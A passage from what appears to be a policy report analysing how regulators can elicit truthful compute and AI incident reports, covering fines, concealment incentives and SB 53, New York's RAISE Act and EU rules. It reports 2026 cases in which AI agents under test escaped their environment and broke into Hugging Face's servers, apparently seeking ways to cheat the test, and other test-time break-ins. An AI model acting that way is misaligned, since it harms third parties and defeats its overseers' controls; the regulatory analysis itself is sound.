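| 95% | 4.9% | 1 | 20 | 37 |
| 90% | 9.7% | 2 | 21 | 27 |
| 80% | 27% | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 50% | 93% | 10 | 11 | 11 |

A fine of 11 is enough to stop a developer from reporting only half its compute use, but smaller understatements are harder to deter. To deter every understatement, the regulator needs a fine of about 21 if it investigates first and about 53 if it fines automatically. Automatic fines would also cost an honest developer an average of 1.2 per report.

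Even without automatic fines, investigations can discourage honest developers from taking part. If an investigation costs an honest developer 20 in staff time and delays, the expected cost is only about 0.5 per report. But over five years of quarterly reports, the developer has about a 37 per cent chance of being investigated at least once if the regulator's errors are independent. The errors may instead be correlated. If the regulator overestimates a developer's utilisation, for example, it may investigate the same honest firm every quarter. A developer will avoid a voluntary scheme if these costs exceed benefits such as lighter supervision. If reporting is compulsory, the developer may keep its models below the threshold or out of the market.

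An investigation also doesn't mean that the developer probably lied. If 5 out of 100 developers report only half their compute use and the rest are honest, about a third of those investigated will be honest. If only 1 in 100 lies, about 70 per cent will be.

Thresholds make small lies more profitable. Suppose a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP saves the full 10 by reporting just under 10²⁵. The chance of an investigation is only about 20 per cent, so the fine must be about 49 to deter the lie. If the regulator investigated reports just below the threshold whenever its estimate exceeded 1.2 × 10²⁵, the chance of catching the lie would rise to 50 per cent, but the regulator would also investigate about 14 per cent of honest developers that had used 9.9 × 10²⁴.

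The law caps fines, which limits how much raising them can help. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined at most €60 million. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, that fine deters a lie only if the lie saves the developer less than about €12 million. Avoiding a delayed release could be worth more than that. The Commission's power to order a model's recall may therefore deter a large developer more than the fine does.

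Better measurement helps more than a stricter trigger. If the standard error were 10 per cent and the regulator investigated differences above 20 per cent, honest developers would face no more investigations than before. But the chance of catching a developer that reported 80 per cent of its compute would rise from 27 to about 66 per cent.

### Penalising inconsistent reports

A regulator that receives reports every quarter can also compare a developer's reports with each other. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, by Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, describes such a scheme for electricity customers with solar panels. The meter shows only a customer's total consumption minus what the panels supply, so the utility can't see the total. The customer reports the total and can't report less than the meter shows.

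Each customer pays for the amount it reports. From the second report onwards, it also pays a penalty of *r* times the change from its previous report. A customer that always reports the truth pays no penalty as long as its consumption is constant. A customer that understates its consumption saves money at first, but if the meter reveals the true figure, it must report more and pay the penalty on the increase.

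Suppose a developer similarly pays a levy of 1 for each unit of compute it reports. It uses 10 units every quarter. A check reveals all of its use with probability *p* and otherwise reveals nothing. With *T* reports, honesty is the developer's best choice if

*r* ≥ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ)/(*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)ᵀ⁻¹).

If *p* is 0.2, the penalty rate must be 9 for two reports, about 6 for four and about 5.3 for eight. The more reports follow a lie, the more likely a check is to expose it, so the necessary rate falls towards 1/*p*, here 5. With two reports and a rate of 9, a developer that hides its use in the first quarter saves 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of paying both a penalty of 90 and the levy of 10 on its second report. On average it pays 20, the same as an honest developer.

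A rate of 1 or less would achieve nothing in this example, because the developer would start hiding its compute use again after each exposure. At a somewhat higher rate, the developer would lie until it was first exposed and then tell the truth.

In practice, a check may reveal only part of a developer's compute use. If each check is equally likely to reveal any share from zero to all, no finite penalty makes the developer completely honest. But Wu and colleagues show that a penalty rate of about 5.3 over eight reports is enough to make it report at least 80 per cent of its use.

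The levy could also be a share of a fixed bill, such as the regulator's budget. Each developer's report then affects what the others pay. With five identical developers and *p* at 0.2, the penalty rate needed to make honesty a developer's best choice whatever the others report is about three times the rate needed when the others are honest.

The scheme suits factories with steady electricity use better than AI developers, whose use jumps when they start a large training run. At a rate of 5.3, an honest developer whose use rose from 10 units to 30 would owe a penalty of about 106. Wu and colleagues extend their results to consumption that varies within a known range, but compute may grow too quickly for a regulator to know the range.

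The penalty also discourages a developer from correcting an earlier lie, because an honest report after a false one counts as a change. The regulator could waive the penalty for developers that correct themselves before a check exposes them. With this waiver and a rate of 6 in the example, a developer with at least five reports left would do better to correct its lie, and it would still gain nothing by lying from the start. A regulator would probably do best to respond to a sudden change in an AI developer's reports by asking questions rather than charging a penalty.

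### A combined scheme for one developer

The following scheme combines these ideas for a regulator, one developer and the cloud company that rents chips to that developer. Some parts exist in EU law, and others are hypothetical.

In the basic report, the developer gives its total compute and the four numbers in the hardware formula. These are not negotiable, because the regulator can't check the total without the four numbers. EU law already requires the total and the method, but doesn't require every developer to list the four numbers.

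The regulator also wants the detailed training logs, which could reveal trade secrets. The two sides have 30 days to agree on who may read the logs, where they may read them, and which details the developer may remove. Suppose, as in the running example, that disclosure on standard terms costs the developer either 20 or 60. Special terms would reduce a cost of 60 to 30, but a cost of 20 only to 15. They would also create extra work for the regulator, at a cost of 10.

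If the two sides also bargained over who should pay for the special terms, the developer would understate how much it needed them. The law therefore sets a fee of 10, which leads each developer to make the efficient choice without having to prove its cost. A high-cost developer asks for the special terms because they would save it 30, and a low-cost developer doesn't because they would save it only 5.

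If the talks fail, the developer must by default disclose the logs on the standard terms. This works like a penalty default, and nobody owes a fine for an honest disagreement. The regulator gains nothing by making the talks fail, because the fee covers only its extra work. The developer still bears a cost of 20 or 40, so it may leave the market if staying is worth less than that.

The cloud company separately reports the number and type of chips and the hours of use. If this differs from the developer's report, the regulator investigates, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as a batch of faulty chips. Crémer and McLean's side bets would instead settle automatically.

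Suppose the cloud company's records and the logs together reduce the regulator's standard error from 20 to 10 per cent, and the regulator investigates differences above 20 per cent. The misreporting fine needed to deter every proportional understatement then falls from about 21 to 12.5, so a fine of 13 is enough. The fine would have to be higher for developers just above a threshold.

The developer might pay the cloud company to support a false report. The regulator would then have only its original estimate, which has an error of 20 per cent. The two companies can share both the saving and the fines, so their fines must add up to at least 21 to deter them. Fines of 13 for the developer and 9 for the cloud company would be enough. The regulator would still need an estimate that didn't rely on either company, perhaps from power records and unannounced inspections.

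| Part | Already in EU law | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report | Total compute and method, within two weeks | Routine report of all four numbers |
| Confidentiality and scope | Protection of trade secrets, informal cooperation | 30 days of talks, special terms for a fixed fee |
| Default if talks fail | Power to demand information | Automatic disclosure on standard terms |
| Cloud company's report | Not part of the developer's notification | Separate report of chips and hours |
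| Misreporting penalty | Fines up to the legal maximum | Fine set by the chance of detection, second fine for the cloud company |

The US proposal would have come closer to the cloud company's report by requiring owners of large clusters to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power, though not how much each customer used.

The scheme works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because no cloud company keeps a second set of records. Chip suppliers could report deliveries, and power companies could report electricity use, but neither sees how the developer used the chips. The regulator would have to inspect the logs on site or accept a larger error in its estimate of compute use and the higher fine that goes with it.

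## Reporting incidents, 2024–2026

A regulator usually knows when a large training run has happened, because the run uses thousands of chips and produces a model. But an incident can happen inside a developer's test system and leave evidence only in logs that no outsider reads, so the regulator may not know there is anything to report, and sometimes the developer doesn't either.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) use "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. They cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI follows the same pattern, most incidents will be near misses, which leave no victim to complain.

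### What a regulator can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm with provable information cannot gain by withholding it, because others will assume the worst. Suppose a developer's records show that its product causes harm between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The regulator orders precautions that cost the developer as much as the harm the regulator expects. The developer can prove its figure or stay silent, but it can't forge the records.

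If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would expect harm of 50 from each, so developers with figures below 50 would do better to show their records. The regulator would then expect those still silent to have figures between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so developers below 75 would show theirs too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the regulator can get everyone else's records without fines.

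This argument works fairly well for compute, because everyone knows that a finished model has a compute total. It fails for incidents, because a firm may have had none to report. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a firm can safely withhold bad news if others think it may have no news.

To adapt the example, suppose an incident has occurred with probability *s*, and its harm is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer can prove that an incident happened but can't prove that none did. Developers then report only incidents with harm below a threshold *t*, which equals the average harm among all silent developers, including those with no incident:

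*t* = 100 × (1 − √(1 − *s*²))/*s*.

| Chance that an incident occurred | Harm the regulator infers from silence | Share of incidents concealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0% |
| 50% | 27 | 73% |
| 20% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 5 | 95% |

When incidents are rare, most developers that file no reports have had no incident, so the regulator can't treat them all as suspects. This lets a developer that has had a serious incident stay silent without standing out.

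A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to sign a quarterly statement that lists its incidents or declares that there were none. A developer could still lie, but a false statement is easier to punish than a failure to report.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) obliges them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

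- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

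Only the last kind can be a near miss.

New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions. The terms in the table come from the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU column covers developers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

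| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines or has reason to believe that an incident occurred, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Without undue delay |
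| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public-records requests | Reports exempt from public-records requests | Protection of trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines available since 2 August 2026 |

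California and New York count their reporting deadlines from different events. In California, a developer that avoids drawing a conclusion from its logs can argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident. New York also counts from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it riskier to leave a suspicious log unexamined.

Both states limit the fines to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer with a large enough model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to report. It can also be hard to tell who has the duty, because it depends on training compute. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to be covered in late January 2026,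 and OpenAI was the only large one.

The EU has two channels for reporting incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of models with systemic risk report to the European Commission's AI Office, following details set out in a code of practice. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain sensitive fields, have a separate reporting duty that began on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type.

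EU law also requires that high-risk systems be logged and that the logs be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual attack may go unrecognised until after the logs have been deleted. They add that the rules don't specify which of an AI agent's actions the logs must record. (An agent is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.) A developer could therefore comply with the logging rule and still be unable to reconstruct an incident.

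Experience elsewhere suggests that firms exploit gaps in such definitions. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of US laws that require firms to report data breaches. Where the law exempted encrypted data, firms did not report breaches even if the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Kesari also found that requiring firms to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices.

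### Who spoke first in 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to KQED, the models were instructed to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that they were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

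Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not know it had anything to report until 20 July, when it worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators later published the details, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

No penalty followed under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out two of the triggers, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The deception trigger is more debatable. The models got round OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a hacking test, and a lawyer could dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI and whether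 the test was designed to provoke deception. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same term as the other two states but has its own definition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even if it had, OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 August, 19 days after Hugging Face's announcement. Under New York's deadline, it would have been due on 23 July.

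Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed its own case. On 30 July it announced the three break-ins, which it had found in its own records. They happened during tests that went back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency, so three to four months passed between the first breach and the announcement. For much of that time the company apparently didn't know. Nothing in the accounts of these breaches suggests death, injury or catastrophic damage, so they probably fell outside SB 53 as well.

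These cases provide little evidence of how developers would respond to a reporting duty. OpenAI came forward after the victim had announced the attack, when concealment would have been difficult and probably embarrassing. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of willingness to disclose, but it came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when journalists and officials were already looking for similar incidents. The cases do show that a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't help while nobody is looking for incidents.

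### The cases nobody knows about

A list of known incidents leaves out every case that the developer concealed and the victim never noticed. Even if every developer on the list eventually admitted its part, that doesn't mean developers usually do.

Suppose there are 100 incidents. Victims notice 30 of them and developers report 20, including six that victims also noticed. Outsiders know of only 44, but they can estimate the total by comparing the two lists. Developers reported six of the 30 incidents that victims noticed, or 20 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of 100.

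This method works only if a victim's knowledge doesn't affect the developer's decision to report. In practice, developers are more likely to admit what a victim already knows. If developers had reported 15 of the 30 incidents that victims noticed and only 5 of the others, the same calculation would give a total of 40, far below the true figure.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public incident databases and found that both relied on voluntary submissions and offered no incentive to report. In one, the AI Incident Database, four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents recorded by May 2024, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets. Such a database can show what kinds of harm get news coverage, but not how often incidents happen or how many a developer has hidden.

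### What makes a developer report

Suppose publicity about an incident would cost a developer 30, and a concealed incident comes to light half the time. A developer that reports its incident pays a fine of *f* and suffers the publicity, so reporting costs it 30 + *f*. A developer that conceals the incident pays nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, it suffers the same publicity and pays a concealment fine of *F*. Reporting is at least as good as concealment if

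30 + *f* ≤ ½ × (30 + *F*), so *F* ≥ 30 + 2*f*.

Even if firms that report pay no fine, the concealment fine must be at least 30, because the publicity itself discourages reporting. Each unit that the regulator charges these firms raises that minimum by two units. If it charges them 20, the concealment fine must be at least 70.

If the regulator keeps reports confidential but concealment becomes public when discovered, the developer can avoid the publicity by reporting. The table gives the smallest concealment fine that makes reporting worthwhile.

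| Chance of discovery | Public report, no fine | Public report, fine of 20 | Confidential report, no fine | Confidential report, fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 | 32.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 120 | 220 | 0 | 70 |
| 10% | 270 | 470 | 0 | 170 |

If a break-in happens at another company, that company may notice it, so the chance of discovery may be high. The chance might be very low for a near miss inside a test system. A regulator that wants to hear about near misses can threaten enormous fines for concealing them, or make reports confidential and stop fining the people who file them.

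California's law relies more on confidentiality than on its fine to get developers to report incidents. Suppose publicity would cost a developer $5 million and a concealed incident has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered. If reports were public, the law would need a concealment fine of $5 million, but its maximum is $1 million. Because the law exempts reports from public-records requests, a developer that reports would lose the $5 million only if the report leaked. Concealment would cost it $3 million on average, half of the $6 million it would lose if discovered, so it does better to report unless it thinks the chance of a leak is above 60 per cent. If the chance of discovery were only 10 per cent, it would do better to conceal the incident once the chance of a leak passed 12 per cent. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, so a developer can't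 assume that the chance of a leak is zero.

Too much protection weakens deterrence, as a full amnesty does. Suppose a precaution costing 25 would prevent an incident. A developer that expects publicity costing 30 will take the precaution, but one that can report in confidence and owes no fine may skip it and report the incident when it happens. To avoid this, the law can protect the report while still making the developer compensate the victims and fix the fault. These costs also make reporting less attractive. But if the developer would face them whenever its role came out, they discourage carelessness even when a fine would discourage reporting.

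### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation has tried to solve this problem since 1975 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other aviation workers report hazards and mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has the space agency NASA run the system. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

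Wei and Heim describe the system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports and revealed safety information unavailable from other sources. They attribute this to protection for reporters, trust in NASA, and the FAA's decision to involve industry early in the design.

The system works alongside compulsory reporting of certain accidents. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. The overlap helps reveal missing cases. A study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of them. Air traffic staff provided 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that other sources had also submitted.

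The Federal Railroad Administration set up a system for reporting near misses similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run one of aviation's other programmes, but the AI industry has virtually none. A close working relationship between developers and an agency might also lead to regulatory capture.

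AI reporting also differs from aviation reporting because a pilot who reports a mistake protects her own licence and may not need the airline's agreement. An AI incident may be visible only in company logs, and an employee who reports it may expose the employer. SB 53 therefore forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If these protections raised the chance of discovery in the example from 50 to 80 per cent, the concealment fine needed to induce reporting would fall from 30 to 7.5, assuming that reports are public and reporters are not fined.

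### Proposed safe harbours

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that sets standards but doesn't enforce them. The hub would collect reports of harm and of situations likely to cause it. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. Croxton and colleagues estimate the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

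Keeping reports confidential from the public may not be enough to get developers to report incidents, because they also fear lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain a detailed record of what went wrong. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies to contribute to a network of such databases, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

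Firms may also deliberately keep fewer records if they expect them to become evidence in lawsuits, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. In a survey they also cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the courts couldn't obtain the reports. People may not do what they say in a survey, but the answer fits the calculation above, since protection from lawsuits reduces the cost of reporting.

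McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might make products safer, but it could leave the regulator with a list of repairs that doesn't explain what went wrong. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where information sharing has a longer history and meets less political resistance. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting.

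*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbour for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. It is meant to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for the harm. In the example, this kind of protection raises the chance that problems are discovered, and it can be combined with protection for developers, which reduces what they lose by reporting.

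Brundage and colleagues also set out four levels of audit and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, so for now an auditor who finds no incident can't certify that none occurred.

A regulator that wants both to learn from incidents and to punish wrongdoing has to keep the two apart. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine these goals successfully, because fear of punishment discourages reports that others could learn from. They suggest a separate system for each goal. For AI, this might mean confidential reporting of near misses to a body without enforcement powers, and compulsory reporting of serious harm to the regulator.

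### What the two sides can negotiate

A developer and a regulator can bargain over the scope of reporting. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

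The proposal could reflect real concern, but in one respect OpenAI had less to lose from it than a competitor with an undisclosed incident would have, because OpenAI's own incident was already public.

Developers and regulators can also negotiate timing. Both states require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the regulator must agree to the change, and the quarterly schedule applies if they can't reach an agreement.

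The parties can also negotiate protection and remedies, including who reads a report, how long the developer has to fix a fault and whether it must repeat its safety tests. But the regulator should commit to reasonable limits before any report arrives, because a developer that expects reporting to bring extra demands that cost it 20 will treat them like a fine of 20. The fine for concealment must then rise from 30 to 70.

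It also helps if the regulator and the developer agree on definitions before an incident, when neither knows which wording will suit it. Afterwards, a developer with something to hide will argue for a definition that excludes what it wants to hide. The regulator might take this as a sign of concealment, but a developer with nothing to hide could want the same definition to protect its trade secrets.

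Negotiation cannot establish whether an incident happened. A developer that is concealing an incident can accept every term the regulator proposes and then report nothing, because the terms apply only to incidents that someone discloses or discovers. A penalty for failing to reach an agreement doesn't help, since the developer has already agreed. The regulator still needs evidence from victims, employees, auditors or the developer's own logs, and a penalty for misreporting that is large enough to make concealment unprofitable.

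### Sharing reports among developers

Several developers could send their reports to a neutral body that removes the names and shares the lessons with everyone who contributes. Suppose a developer loses 5 by filing a report, mainly because it might leak, and gains 2 from each report another member files. If only contributors see the reports, a developer joins when at least three others do, since it then gains at least 6. With only two others, it gains 4 and stays out. A scheme that starts too small may therefore never grow, which may partly explain the railway system's poor participation. If the body started with its own inspection findings, and these were worth 4 to each member, a developer would join even if only one other did.

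A member could still report a trivial fault, receive everyone else's lessons and withhold its worst incident. The mechanisms for pooled data would detect little of this, because they compare samples of the same thing, and one developer's incidents are weak evidence about another's.

Comparing accounts of the same event is more useful. At least two parties, the victim and the developer, could give accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. If victims, cloud companies and employees could all report to the same body, that body could look for events that one of them reported but the developer did not. A missing report would justify an investigation.

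Some incidents may involve two developers' models, in which case each developer's chance of being found out depends partly on whether the other reports. Suppose the body charges neither developer for reporting, the fine for concealment is 30, and nobody else can discover the incident. Under the formula, each developer does best to report if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to report. If each expects the other to stay silent, both can conceal the incident safely. Random audits of the logs would make concealment less attractive, but if audits were the only way to discover incidents and found a tenth of those concealed, the fine would have to be 270 to deter concealment.

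One disclosure can also make people look harder at the rest of the industry. If the chance of discovery rises from 20 to 50 per cent after a competitor's announcement, the concealment fine needed falls from 120 to 30. The order of events in July 2026 is consistent with this, although Anthropic might have published its findings anyway. Within days of a serious incident, a regulator could ask every developer to search its logs for the same pattern and sign a statement of what it found.

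On 4 September 2026 the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety framework on the pace of development, with independent third-party verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such an agreement could include shared incident reports. The developers would first need to know how competition law treats such sharing, which Wei and Heim list among the questions governments should clarify. The verifiers would also need access to the logs, because developers in such an agreement could coordinate what they leave out.

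California's first summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the state to combine the reports and remove the developers' names. If the summary contains few incidents, readers won't be able to tell from it whether few occurred, few met the definition or few developers reported them.
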